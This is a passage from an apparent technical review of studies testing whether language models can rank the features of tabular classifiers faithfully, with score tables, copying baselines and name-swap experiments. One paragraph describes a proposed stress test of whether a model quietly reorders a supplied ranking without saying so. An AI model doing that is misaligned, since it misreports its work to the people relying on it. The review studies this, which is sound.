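Kroeger and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training data, drew random cases from it and ranked the features of each case with one of six standard methods. The published template contains only feature values, outputs and ranked lists, with no instructions, and the features again have letters instead of names. Kroeger and colleagues conclude that four examples are enough for GPT-4 to mimic any of the six methods.

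These are the scores for the logistic regression on three of the data sets:

| Data set | Chance | GPT-4 imitating the gradient | Gradient | GPT-4 imitating SHAP | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood | 0.625 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.773 |
| Recidivism | 0.583 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Adult | 0.538 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 0.676 | 0.662 |

The scores average feature agreement over every K up to the number of features, so a random ranking would score above one half on average. The score of 0.684 on Blood is only 16% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

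The near-perfect gradient scores are weak evidence because a logistic regression's gradient ranking is the same for every case. All four examples therefore show the same list, which is also the right answer for the new case. LIME's lists for a logistic regression also barely change from case to case, and GPT-4 scored 1.000 on the Blood dataset when it imitated them.

On Adult, GPT-4 scored 0.938, while copying would have scored 0.999. The standard error of GPT-4's score is below 0.0005, so it seems to have made much the same mistakes for almost every case. Newer language models copy more reliably. When Geng and colleagues gave three of them a finished list of 24 features to reproduce, the only error in 3,000 answers was one altered feature name.

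Kroeger and colleagues scored both GPT-4's lists and SHAP's lists against the coefficients. The SHAP columns therefore don't measure how closely GPT-4 imitated SHAP, because two lists can agree equally well with the coefficients without resembling each other.

The logistic regression's coefficients are the same for every case, so shuffling the SHAP rankings among the cases wouldn't change SHAP's average score. If GPT-4 ignored the new case and copied the ranking from a randomly drawn example, it would therefore score exactly the same as SHAP on average. Kroeger and colleagues treat similar scores as a sign of successful imitation, but for the logistic regression, copying would produce them too.

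On Adult, though, GPT-4's imitation of Gradient × Input agreed better with the coefficients than Gradient × Input itself did (0.665 against 0.627), and its PGI was much higher (0.150 against 0.099). So GPT-4 was neither reproducing Gradient × Input nor simply copying lists at random. It may have altered the lists or favoured some examples over others.

The sample prompt for Recidivism shows how easily a model could copy an example's answer. One example has the list A, C, B, F, D, E and another has A, B, C, E, F, D. The new defendant has the same predicted class as the second example and the same values for D, E and F, so the obvious answer is to copy the second list. That answer would probably be decent, since the Kendall's tau between even the two example lists is 0.6.

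A neural network provides a better test, because its gradient ranking can differ between cases. GPT-4 also came close to the gradient ranking on the network, with a PGI of 0.230 against 0.234 on Adult and 0.178 against 0.185 on Credit. But PGI depends heavily on the top feature, and the network may have the same top feature in almost every case. To know whether GPT-4 adapted its ranking to each case, one would need to compare its PGI with that of a ranking copied from the worked explanations.

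Kroeger and colleagues also report that GPT-4, when shown worked explanations, found the logistic regression's top feature in 49% of cases on Recidivism, 76% on Blood, 92% on Adult and 93% on Credit. It's unclear which examples the prompts contained. The 76% on Blood and the feature agreement of 1.000 must come from different answers, because an agreement of 1.000 requires the right top feature every time. If the examples came from LIME, copying the first letter of any list would have been right at least 99% of the time.

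Worked explanations clearly helped GPT-4 give usable answers. With the plain prompt of perturbed cases, it declined to answer or broke the format on 18% of the Adult cases for the logistic regression, but with worked explanations it never did.

### Two extreme borrowers

Geng and colleagues kept the real feature names. With their two solved examples, the riskiest and the safest borrower in the training data, mean Overlap@4 rose for every language model:

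| Classifier | Language model | No examples | Two examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 |
| Logistic regression | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.066 | 0.182 |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| XGBoost | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Chance is 0.167, so Gemini only went from below chance to slightly above it. GPT-4-turbo improved a lot for the logistic regression. The number of borrowers for whom it found none of the right features fell from 155 to 13, out of 500. It found three or four of the right features for 128 borrowers, up from a previous maximum of two for any borrower. On average, it still found only about half of the right features.

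The prompt may have limited the language models' performance because it includes an instruction to use only the new borrower's values. A model that followed this instruction literally would ignore the examples.

When the language models had to rank all 24 features, the examples mostly helped near the top of the list. Each cell shows the overlap without examples and then with two:

| Classifier | Language model | K=5 | K=10 | K=15 | K=20 |
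| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.392 → 0.609 | 0.475 → 0.670 | 0.647 → 0.769 | 0.827 → 0.947 |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.210 → 0.536 | 0.537 → 0.665 | 0.773 → 0.762 | 0.892 → 0.904 |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.228 → 0.423 | 0.400 → 0.536 | 0.610 → 0.686 | 0.821 → 0.892 |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.242 → 0.315 | 0.487 → 0.543 | 0.667 → 0.697 | 0.859 → 0.887 |
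| Either | Random guessing | 0.208 | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.833 |

Gemini again returned no complete lists. GPT-4-turbo had always returned all 24 features when given no examples, but once it was shown examples, it failed to do so for 31 borrowers with the logistic regression and 6 with XGBoost.

Kendall's tau over the shared features changed as follows:

| Classifier | Language model | K=5 | K=10 | K=15 | K=20 |
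| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.060 → 0.096 | 0.171 → 0.287 | 0.083 → 0.365 | 0.126 → 0.399 |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.108 → −0.144 | −0.238 → 0.123 | −0.113 → 0.260 | 0.159 → 0.358 |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.247 → 0.204 | 0.160 → 0.247 | 0.056 → 0.210 | 0.068 → 0.154 |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.217 → 0.262 | 0.256 → 0.176 | 0.166 → 0.150 | 0.115 → 0.115 |

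For the logistic regression, the two language models put about 70% of the shared pairs in the right order at K=20, up from 56–58%. For XGBoost, GPT-4-turbo improved from 53% to 58%, and Claude did not improve.

At K=5 with examples, GPT-4-turbo's top five features for the logistic regression included about three from the reference, yet it put those features in almost random order. Claude's ordering was slightly worse than random.

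### How much would repeating the examples score?

Geng and colleagues don't report this, but their published lists allow a rough guess for the logistic regression.

In the two examples, the safest borrower's top four features are annual income, the two FICO scores and loan sub-grade. The riskiest borrower's top four add loan amount, monthly payment and recent credit inquiries, for a total of seven different features. In the sample ranking from the copying test, the top six features are all among these seven.

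Suppose a language model wrote down the safest borrower's four features, then the three new ones from the riskiest borrower, then the other 17 in random order. Against that published ranking, it would on average score:

| Ranking | Overlap@5 | Overlap@10 | Overlap@15 | Overlap@20 | Tau at K=20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples' features first, one borrower | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
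| GPT-4-turbo, average | 0.609 | 0.670 | 0.769 | 0.947 | 0.399 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, average | 0.536 | 0.665 | 0.762 | 0.904 | 0.358 |

One borrower is far too few for a baseline, and this one may be unusually easy. Still, repetition could plausibly account for the whole improvement near the top of the list. The language models did better than repetition only at K=15 and K=20, where Claude's overlaps were already about as high without any examples.

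Repetition would also explain the odd K=5 column. The safest borrower's list starts with annual income, whereas the published ranking puts income below the FICO scores and sub-grade. Copying the list gets all four features right but orders three of the six pairs wrongly, which gives a tau of zero. The example is misleading about income because the safest borrower has a recorded income of $6,000,000, which is 200 times that of the California borrower in the sample prompt. With the same coefficient, income therefore contributes 200 times as much.

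FICO scores vary much less. If the inputs are uncentred, the riskiest borrower's FICO scores contribute only 5% more than the safest borrower's. Both FICO columns are in a borrower's top four unless at least three other features contribute more. At least three did for the riskiest borrower, who has a $25,000 loan with a sub-grade of F5, but this may be uncommon for ordinary loans. If so, any list that includes both FICO columns would score at least 0.5 for most borrowers, which is about what GPT-4-turbo averaged.

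Geng and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on XGBoost to its nonlinearity. They argue that its SHAP values depend on the individual borrower, while the logistic regression's contributions are "more globally structured". This is close to the copying objection, since a language model can reuse a ranking that has a stable global structure from one borrower to the next.

The choice of extreme borrowers as examples probably matters as well. An extreme borrower's top features by SHAP value tend to be those on which that borrower is unusual. Revolving balance ranks second for XGBoost's riskiest borrower, whose balance is $102,318, compared with $18,608 for the California borrower. A ranking that reflects such a large balance is a poor one to copy for ordinary borrowers, so typical borrowers might have been better examples for XGBoost.

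A fairer test would separately score the borrowers whose top four features differ most from those in both examples. Repeating the examples' rankings would give a poor score for these borrowers, so a good score would be evidence that the language model had learned something about how feature values determine the ranking.

### What could more examples teach?

In principle, ranked examples contain more than a list to copy. With coefficient contributions, feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$ when $|\beta_i x_i| > |\beta_j x_j|$, which means that

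$$\frac{|\beta_i|}{|\beta_j|} > \frac{|x_j|}{|x_i|}$$

Each ordered pair of numeric features in an example bounds the ratio of their coefficients. For the riskiest borrower, a loan amount of $25,000 ranks above a monthly payment of $686.80, so the ratio of the loan-amount coefficient to the payment coefficient must be above 0.0275. The California borrower wants $2,000 and would pay $66.16 a month, so loan amount ranks higher for this borrower only if the ratio is above 0.0331. The example therefore doesn't determine the order. An example in which the monthly payment ranked higher would add an upper bound, and each further example could narrow the range.

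If the examples also showed the size of each contribution, one example would be enough to find the exact coefficient of every numeric feature whose value isn't zero, by dividing the contribution by that value.

A language model that reasoned this way should improve steadily with more examples. Menevse and colleagues tested this by varying the number of examples and the number of numeric and categorical features. The language models performed about as well as LIME only when there were few examples, and their performance levelled off or declined as the prompts grew. A language model that picks up which features usually rank high should level off, since a few examples are enough for that. The declines resemble GPT-4's trouble with 64 perturbed cases, where prompt length was the likely cause.

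Matching LIME is also a low standard in this test. For a logistic regression, the MIAS scores that Menevse and colleagues used are the coefficient contributions, as in the credit-risk test. In *Evaluating Local Explanations with MIAS*, Rahnama reports how LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that needs only query access) performed on 20 tabular data sets. The researchers counted a method as faithful on a data set if its rankings had an average Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the true ones. Both methods passed on most data sets for linear regression but failed on most for logistic regression, even though they were explaining the log-odds, which are linear in the features.

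SHAP's different reference point could explain part of its failure, but SHAP usually passed on linear regression, where the reference point also differs. Rahnama and colleagues found that the results also depended on the number of correlated features, the classifier's accuracy and how they preprocessed the data. A language model that does as well as LIME on a logistic regression may therefore still rank many features wrongly.

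Geng and colleagues also cite *IMPACT* by Mohanty, Francis and colleagues (2025) as showing that language models with few-shot prompts can reproduce the attribution patterns of standard methods in disease prevention. But *IMPACT* does not test this. It describes a system that recommends changes to a person's health measurements, such as a lower body mass index, to reduce the predicted risks of stroke and diabetes together. XGBoost and LightGBM predict the risks, and a genetic algorithm searches for the changes. The language model, Gemini Pro, only translates the user's requests into database queries. Mohanty and colleagues never ask it to rank features, and they don't compare its output with SHAP or LIME.

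## Do the rankings follow the classifier or the feature names?

If two classifiers lead to the same prompt, a language model gives the same answer for both, however differently they work. This limits its average Overlap@K, just as it limits Kendall's tau for rankings based on names alone. Let $A$ and $B$ be the true top-K sets of the two classifiers, which share a fraction $s$ of their features, and let $T$ be the language model's top K. Then

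$$|T \cap A| + |T \cap B| = |T \cap (A \cup B)| + |T \cap A \cap B| \le K + sK$$

The left side counts a feature twice if it is in both $A$ and $B$, so the right side adds those features a second time. The first term on the right is at most $K$ because $T$ has only $K$ features, and the second is at most $sK$ because $A$ and $B$ have only that many in common. Dividing by $2K$ shows that the average Overlap@K with the two classifiers cannot exceed $(1+s)/2$. This limit also holds when answers vary from run to run, because it holds for each answer and therefore for their average.

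If the two top-four lists share two features, for example, the limit is 0.75. LightGBM's and Gemma 2 9B's lists share two in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*. Among the ten features whose importance the paper lists, LightGBM's top four are sub-grade, annual income, loan term and interest rate. Gemma's are grade, sub-grade, revolving utilisation and annual income.

The limit is loose when classifiers are similar. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the average Overlap@10 between pairs of the five classifiers' lists is 0.86, which puts the limit at 0.93. Repeating one classifier's list for all five would score about 0.89 on average. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that a language model has learned anything about a particular classifier.

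In the credit-risk test by Geng and colleagues, when the prompts include no solved examples, those about the same borrower differ only in the name of the classifier ("Logistic Regression" or "XGBoost") and the predicted probability of default. Without more information in the prompt, there is a limit to how well even a better language model could score. The actual scores were far below any plausible limit, so the limit doesn't explain them.

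### What happens when the names change?

One way to find out whether a language model follows names is to move them. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure was:

1. Describe every column of a table by its name and summary statistics, such as the mean, standard deviation and range. The prompt contains no rows and hides the names of the data set and the outcome.
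2. Have Qwen choose a subset of the columns.
3. Repeat this with anonymous names, and again with the real names shuffled so that every name is on the wrong column. The statistics stay with their columns.
4. Train XGBoost on the chosen columns and measure how well it predicts.

Renaming can also change how many columns Qwen chooses, and more columns often give better predictions. Memar and colleagues therefore made each anonymised or shuffled selection the same size as the matching original. They used six tables, with four selections per condition and five data splits.

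The table gives R² for the three datasets with a numeric outcome and AUROC for the three with classes. Some values are calculated from differences that the paper reports.

| Names | Ames housing, R² | Other two numeric outcomes, mean R² | Classification, mean AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.886 | 0.39 | 0.775 |
| Anonymised | 0.854 | 0.11 | 0.759 |
| Shuffled | 0.542 | 0.32 | 0.767 |

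The clearest result is for the Ames data, which has 80 columns describing houses. Shuffling the feature names cut R² from 0.886 to 0.542. The names Qwen chose before and after shuffling had a Jaccard overlap of 0.363, which for lists of equal length means about 53% were the same. The columns behind those names had an overlap of 0.000. Qwen kept choosing many of the same names even though the statistics next to them now described different columns. The other 47% could have changed because of ordinary variation between answers or because Qwen reacted to the mismatched statistics.

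The drop of 0.344 measures how much Qwen's choice depends on the names, but it overstates how much the names help. *Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing correct names with altered names to measure sensitivity, and with neutral names to measure benefit. On Ames, the benefit is only 0.032. The remaining 0.312 is harm from the altered names, which led Qwen away from informative columns, some of which a roughly arbitrary choice would have included.

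The gain from using correct feature names instead of neutral ones can be larger or smaller than the loss from shuffling the names. Sheem and colleagues reanalysed TabLLM, a language model trained to classify rows written as text. On German credit data, shuffling the names lowered its AUROC by 0.066, but correct names were no better than neutral ones (a difference of −0.003). On bank marketing data, correct names raised AUROC by 0.089 over neutral ones, but shuffled names did slightly better than correct ones. The researchers also found 18 explicit claims in nine published studies that information of this kind improves predictions, only one of which came with a comparison that clearly isolated the benefit.

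On the other two tables with numeric outcomes, anonymous names did much worse than shuffled ones, which is surprising if wrong names mislead the model. Most of the gap between original and anonymous names comes from the Parkinson's disease data, where R² was 0.712 with the original names and 0.296 with anonymous ones. Perhaps a few columns contain most of the predictive information there, and the selections made with anonymous names missed them by chance.

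For classification, the effects were small. The original names beat anonymous ones by 0.016 and shuffled ones by 0.008, and the difference was close to zero on a student dropout table. Memar and colleagues treat all the comparisons as descriptive because, with only five splits, even a difference in the same direction on every split can't reach the usual significance threshold.

Qwen chose the columns before the researchers trained XGBoost, so this experiment tests feature selection rather than the explanation of a fitted classifier. It still shows that a language model can choose the wrong columns because of their names when nothing in the prompt connects the columns to the outcome. That connection is also missing when someone asks for a ranking from feature names alone.

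### Names against evidence

*Variable names provide priors* reports a better-controlled experiment on larger and newer language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The experiment used 25 prediction tasks built from known formulas in which two inputs play different roles. One formula describes how far a beam bends, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. The prompt contained five solved examples, all with equal depth and width, so the model could not tell from them which input mattered more. It then had to predict the bending of beams with unequal depth and width.

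The language models were, in effect, ranking two features based on their names. The researchers scored each prediction from +1, if it followed the roles in the formula, to −1, if it followed the reverse roles. With the correct names, the median score was between 0.61 and 0.98, depending on the type of formula. With neutral descriptions, it was 0. When the researchers swapped the two names, the median across all 25 tasks turned negative, and the sign reversed in 68.6% of 2,500 paired comparisons.

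Examples in the prompt can override the names. The researchers replaced some or all of the five examples with ones in which the two inputs differed and the result contradicted the names. When all five contradicted the names, the median score fell to −0.24, compared with −0.86 when the inputs had neutral descriptions. So the examples influenced the language models, but the names weakened that influence. With 20 contradicting examples, the names had almost no influence. For four of the five language models, the shift closely matched Bayesian updating, in which the names set the starting belief and each example revises it.

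In the ranking tests, the feature names should largely determine the ranking when a prompt contains only one borrower and one predicted probability, because almost nothing in it could contradict what the names suggest. Many input-output pairs could provide enough evidence to change that ranking. Kroeger and colleagues' prompts used letters instead of names, so GPT-4 had no assumptions from feature names to overcome. Finding the most important feature would probably be harder with real names and 24 columns, because each example would provide much less information about any one feature than in a task with two inputs.

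### Language models as classifiers

When a language model itself acts as the classifier, one can compare its SHAP values with what it states about the features.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* did this with four small open-weight language models and three tasks (company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences). The researchers gave each language model one feature at a time and asked whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. They took the actual direction from the correlation between the feature's value and its SHAP value over 250 cases, counting anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. They also compared each language model's SHAP ranking with LightGBM's. These are averages over the three tasks:

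| Language model | Stated direction matches its own SHAP values | The same, when also asked for a reason | Kendall's tau with LightGBM's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 0.03 |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 0 |

Each percentage rests on only 47 features, so the results for Qwen and Mistral are compatible with guessing. Gemma did clearly better than that.

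The researchers attribute the mismatch between the effects a language model states and the effects in its own predictions to word associations. When a feature's name contains "profit" or "liabilities", they argue, the model states whatever effect that word suggests. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of word associations. The prompts for the predictions contained the same names, so word associations should have influenced the predictions too.

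The question was also ambiguous because it asked about a feature's impact "on the classification task". A language model might answer "positive" for profit because profit helps predict bankruptcy or is good for a company, even though higher profit makes bankruptcy less likely. This wording could explain some of the mismatch.

The low agreement with LightGBM is less surprising given that the language models were weak classifiers. Their average AUROC over the three tasks ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, and two of the models did worse than chance on the licence data. There is little reason to expect a classifier that predicts badly to use the same features as one that predicts well.

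*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, the companion study on loan data, found that LightGBM and the language models shared top features but ranked them in a different order. A higher interest rate, one of these features, raised the predicted probability of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. Most people would expect it to lower the probability, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM probably differs because it also uses sub-grade, which already reflects most of that risk. Someone who explained LightGBM from the feature names would therefore get the direction of the interest rate's effect wrong.

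All three language models generated statements that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, which matched LightGBM's SHAP values. But Gemma's own SHAP values showed the opposite effect at high ratios, so its statement described LightGBM better than it described Gemma.

Fine-tuning a language model on the table seems to bring its feature ranking closer to a tree ensemble's. In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the Adult census data. They measured a feature's importance by leaving its name and value out of the prompt, in many combinations with other features, and recording how much the predicted probabilities changed. The resulting global ranking had a Spearman correlation of about 0.65 with XGBoost's SHAP ranking. That corresponds to a Kendall's tau of very roughly 0.47, well above the near-zero values for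 models that weren't fine-tuned, although the data and methods differ.

Chaudhary and colleagues also observed that their language model gave more weight than XGBoost did to text-rich features, such as occupation and education, while XGBoost relied more on numeric features, such as hours worked per week. This fits the idea that language models rely on the meanings of words, but it is a qualitative observation about one model, and the two rankings use different measures of importance. The values of these text-rich features are also words, so the feature names may not explain the difference.

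These studies are only indirect evidence about explaining a separate classifier. When a language model explains its own prediction, it is describing a process that took place inside it, whether or not it can do so accurately. When it explains XGBoost, its only information about that classifier is in the prompt. A language model could therefore be good at one task and bad at the other. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also takes a more favorable view of self-explanation than *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, arguing that language models' explanations of their own answers help others predict how they will behave.

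### When following the names is reasonable

Feature names give language models useful information. In *Variable names provide priors*, adding the correct names to a prompt with five examples raised the median R² by 0.343 and improved predictions in 93 of the 100 combinations of language model and data set. Most of the gain depended on the names being on the right columns. It fell to 0.046 when the names were on the wrong columns, and names from an unrelated field caused a small loss. GPT-4's success at choosing features from names alone is further evidence that the names are informative.

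Well-trained classifiers also tend to agree with one another, and with the process that generated the data. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* contains a simple demonstration with 10,000 simulated credit scores, computed from four independent features. The author trained five types of accurate model on them and compared their average SHAP values with the true ones:

| | Credit inquiries | Length of history | Utilisation | Delinquencies |
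| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

The paper presents this as evidence that equally accurate models can have different explanations. But all five rank inquiries first and history second, and they differ only on two features that are nearly tied in the true formula. An analyst who knew the formula but had never seen the models would get at least two of the top three features right every time. Real cases are harder for the analyst because features are correlated and the true formula is unknown. Still, a good domain prior could produce a decent feature ranking for many ordinary classifiers.

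People often want an explanation so they can check whether a classifier relies on the features they would expect. Suppose a lender accidentally leaves a column in the training data that the system fills in only after a default, or a classifier relies on the borrower's state because of a quirk in that data. A ranking based on feature names would still list income and credit score, and the auditor would see nothing wrong. Such rankings might be right for 95 classifiers out of 100 and still be useless for this purpose, because they would be the same for the other five.

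### Tests that would separate the two

Scores against a single reference ranking can't distinguish a faithful ranking from a good domain prior. Changing the classifier while keeping the names, or the names while keeping the classifier, can:

| Change | Ranking that follows the names | Faithful ranking | Has anyone tried it with language models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap in a different classifier | Stays the same | Changes to match the new classifier | Nearly, by Geng and colleagues |
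| Retrain the classifier on shuffled outcomes | Stays the same | Changes substantially | Apparently not for rankings of a tabular classifier |
| Exchange the names of two columns | Moves with the names | Stays with the columns | For feature selection and numerical prediction |

**Swapping the classifier.** Ask the language model about the same cases with two classifiers, $A$ and $B$, and call its lists $L_A$ and $L_B$. Then score each list against both reference rankings:

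$$D = \frac{O(L_A, A) + O(L_B, B)}{2} - \frac{O(L_A, B) + O(L_B, A)}{2}$$

Here $O$ is Overlap@K. If the language model's rankings don't depend on the classifier, the two lists are the same on average and $D$ is zero, no matter how high the individual scores are. If both lists are perfect, $D$ is $1-s$, which is 0.5 when the two classifiers share two of their top four features.

Geng and colleagues have most of what this test needs, at least for any borrowers who were in both classifiers' samples. They would need to score each list against both classifiers' references, using the same definition of importance for both. The prompt should also contain enough input-output pairs to distinguish the classifiers. Otherwise, a score near zero would only confirm the same-prompt limit.

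Sarpong and Commey describe two checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. One replaces a model's weights with random values, and the other trains the model on shuffled outcome labels. An attribution method that gives much the same answer after either change is not explaining the model. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) gives an idea of a passing result. After the researchers randomised the last layer of a neural network, SHAP's new ranking had a correlation of only 0.11 with its old one. The correlation was 0.30 for the gradient and 0.49, the highest, for a method that removes one feature at a time.

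For the loan data, one could shuffle the default labels among borrowers and retrain the classifier. The new classifier would have learned only noise, so a language model that still put income and FICO scores at the top of most lists would be following the names. The prompt would contain a hint of the change, because a well-regularised classifier trained on shuffled labels would give almost every borrower a default probability of about 14%. Ranking the features at random each time would also keep income and FICO scores from topping most lists, so the test is informative only alongside a measure of accuracy.

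*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* recommends such a check but doesn't run it. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* reports a "Randomization Check" for GPT-4o's explanations, but that test keeps the classifier unchanged and perturbs supposedly unimportant features to see whether predictions stay the same.

Replacing feature names with letters shows what a language model can do without a domain prior, but it doesn't show whether the model would follow the names or the evidence about the classifier when the two conflict. Swapping names creates that conflict. For instance, one could label the income column "number of open accounts" and the accounts column "annual income" without changing the classifier.

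A language model can detect the swap from the values, since 30,000 is an implausible number of open accounts. It would be better to swap columns with similar values, or to standardise the columns first. But rescaling makes names less useful, because a name helps partly by indicating what a typical value is. In *Variable names provide priors*, changing the scales reduced the benefit of correct names from 0.343 to 0.234.

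Other information can reveal what an anonymous label stands for. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) had a language model predict a classifier's output with the help of explanations. The paper replaced class names with labels such as "Class 0", but an explanation that linked this label to the concept "surgeon" revealed the class. In a loan table, values such as "CA" or "home improvement" would identify a renamed column just as easily. Renaming also removes the ordinary meaning of a name together with any memory of the data set it came from. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) makes this point about its own masking experiment, which therefore includes two synthetic data sets from 2025.

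Geng and colleagues suggest two further stress tests that they did not run. One adds decoy features to the table. The other gives the language model the borrower's values and a shuffled ranking, to see whether it reports the ranking as given or reorders it without saying so to make it look more sensible. The second test matters even for people who only want a language model to put a computed ranking into words.

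The most informative experiment would give the language model real feature names, with two of them swapped, and perturbed cases that show how the classifier behaves. Nobody appears to have done this for feature rankings. The beam experiment is the closest, and its outcome depended heavily on the language model. With five examples, the names accounted for an estimated 81% of Gemini 3 Flash's prediction and 4% of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

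## When do correlations point to the wrong features?

When feature names don't help, the obvious way to rank features is to look for columns that change with the output. Kroeger and colleagues tell GPT-4 to do this in their guided prompt. The method is sound when the rows are copies of one case with independent random noise added. With ordinary table rows, it can get the order of the features and the direction of their effects wrong, and it can even give a high rank to a feature the classifier ignores.

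### Independent noise around one case

Let $x$ be the case to explain and $f$ the classifier's output. Add noise $z_j$ to each feature, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ is smooth, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(z_j,\, f(x+z)\bigr) = \sigma^2\, \mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x+z)\right]$$

The expectation on the right is the classifier's slope in feature $j$, averaged over the noisy copies. Since $\sigma^2$ is the same for every feature, sorting the features by covariance also sorts them by average local slope. The identity is called Stein's lemma and is usually cited to Stein (1981), *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*.

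The proof takes one integration by parts. With a single feature, the normal density $p$ satisfies $p'(z) = -z\,p(z)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathrm{E}[z f(x+z)] = \int z f(x+z)\, p(z)\, dz = -\sigma^2 \int f(x+z)\, p'(z)\, dz = \sigma^2 \int f'(x+z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

The boundary terms vanish because $p$ falls to zero quickly. The left side is the covariance because the noise has mean zero. With several features, we hold the noise in the others fixed, apply the same argument to feature $j$, and average over the others. This step requires the noise to be independent across features.

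The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so the covariances are too. An LLM that read the noisy copies perfectly would therefore recover the coefficient ranking. To get each feature's contribution, it would still have to multiply by the case's value for that feature.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that two standard methods converge to this same average slope: SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME that fits an ordinary linear regression to the noisy copies. Their theorem also covers noise that is correlated between features, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The slopes are then the list of covariances multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$.

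The output of a tree ensemble such as XGBoost is flat between thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. For these models, the covariance measures the slope of the smoothed output, which is the average output over noisy copies of the case, as the case moves. A threshold three noise standard deviations from the case contributes only about 1% as much as one at the case. With small noise, the covariance therefore reflects only nearby thresholds, but SHAP can assign a large attribution to a feature whose value is far past a threshold.

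### Keeping only the most confident copies

Kroeger and colleagues say they chose the noisy copies on which the classifier was most confident, and their published prompts are consistent with this. The noise in the selected copies is neither normal nor independent, so Stein's lemma no longer applies directly.

For a logistic regression, the selection does no harm. Both the classifier's confidence and its label $y$ depend on the noise only through the total change in log-odds, $t = \sum_k \beta_k z_k$. The average noise in feature $j$ at a given $t$ is proportional to $\beta_j$, so

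$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_j, y \mid \text{selected}) = \frac{\beta_j}{\sum_k \beta_k^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(t, y \mid \text{selected})$$

The last factor is the same for every feature, so selection does not change their order. The formula also shows that 0/1 labels are good enough for this, given enough rows.

Selecting only the copies with the most extreme scores can reverse the feature ranking when the classifier is curved. Suppose the score changes by $4z_1 + z_2^3$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the noise added to features 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average slopes are 4 and 3, so feature 1 should rank first. But the most extreme scores come mainly from large values of $z_2$, because it is cubed. In the eight highest-scoring of 10,000 copies, feature 2 is typically more than 3 above its original value, while feature 1 is only about 0.5 above on average. In the eight lowest, the features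 shift by similar amounts in the opposite direction. These 16 rows therefore make feature 2 look far more important than feature 1.

### Ordinary rows of a table

In real tables, the features are correlated with each other. Suppose features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, feature 3 is independent of both, and all three have a variance of 1. The classifier's score is

$$s = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.9x_3$$

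The covariance of feature 2 with the score is $2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$. It includes the effect of feature 1, which usually moves in the same direction and has a larger coefficient.

| | Coefficient | Covariance with the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Feature 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Feature 2 drops from second place to third, and its sign flips. An applicant who relied on the covariance would think that raising feature 2 raises the score, when it actually lowers it. The unexpected direction of the interest rate's effect in LightGBM may be a real example of this.

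More rows would not help, because these are the exact covariances. What helps is the correction from Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, which needs the correlations among the features as well. For feature 2, it gives

$$\beta_2 = \frac{0.8 - 0.9 \times 1.1}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{-0.19}{0.19} = -1$$

The correction subtracts two similar numbers and divides by a small one, so it is sensitive to error. Estimating the 0.8 as 0.9 would give a coefficient of about −0.47 instead of −1. A language model without tools more or less has to make rough estimates of the covariances from a list of rows, and these are unlikely to be accurate enough.

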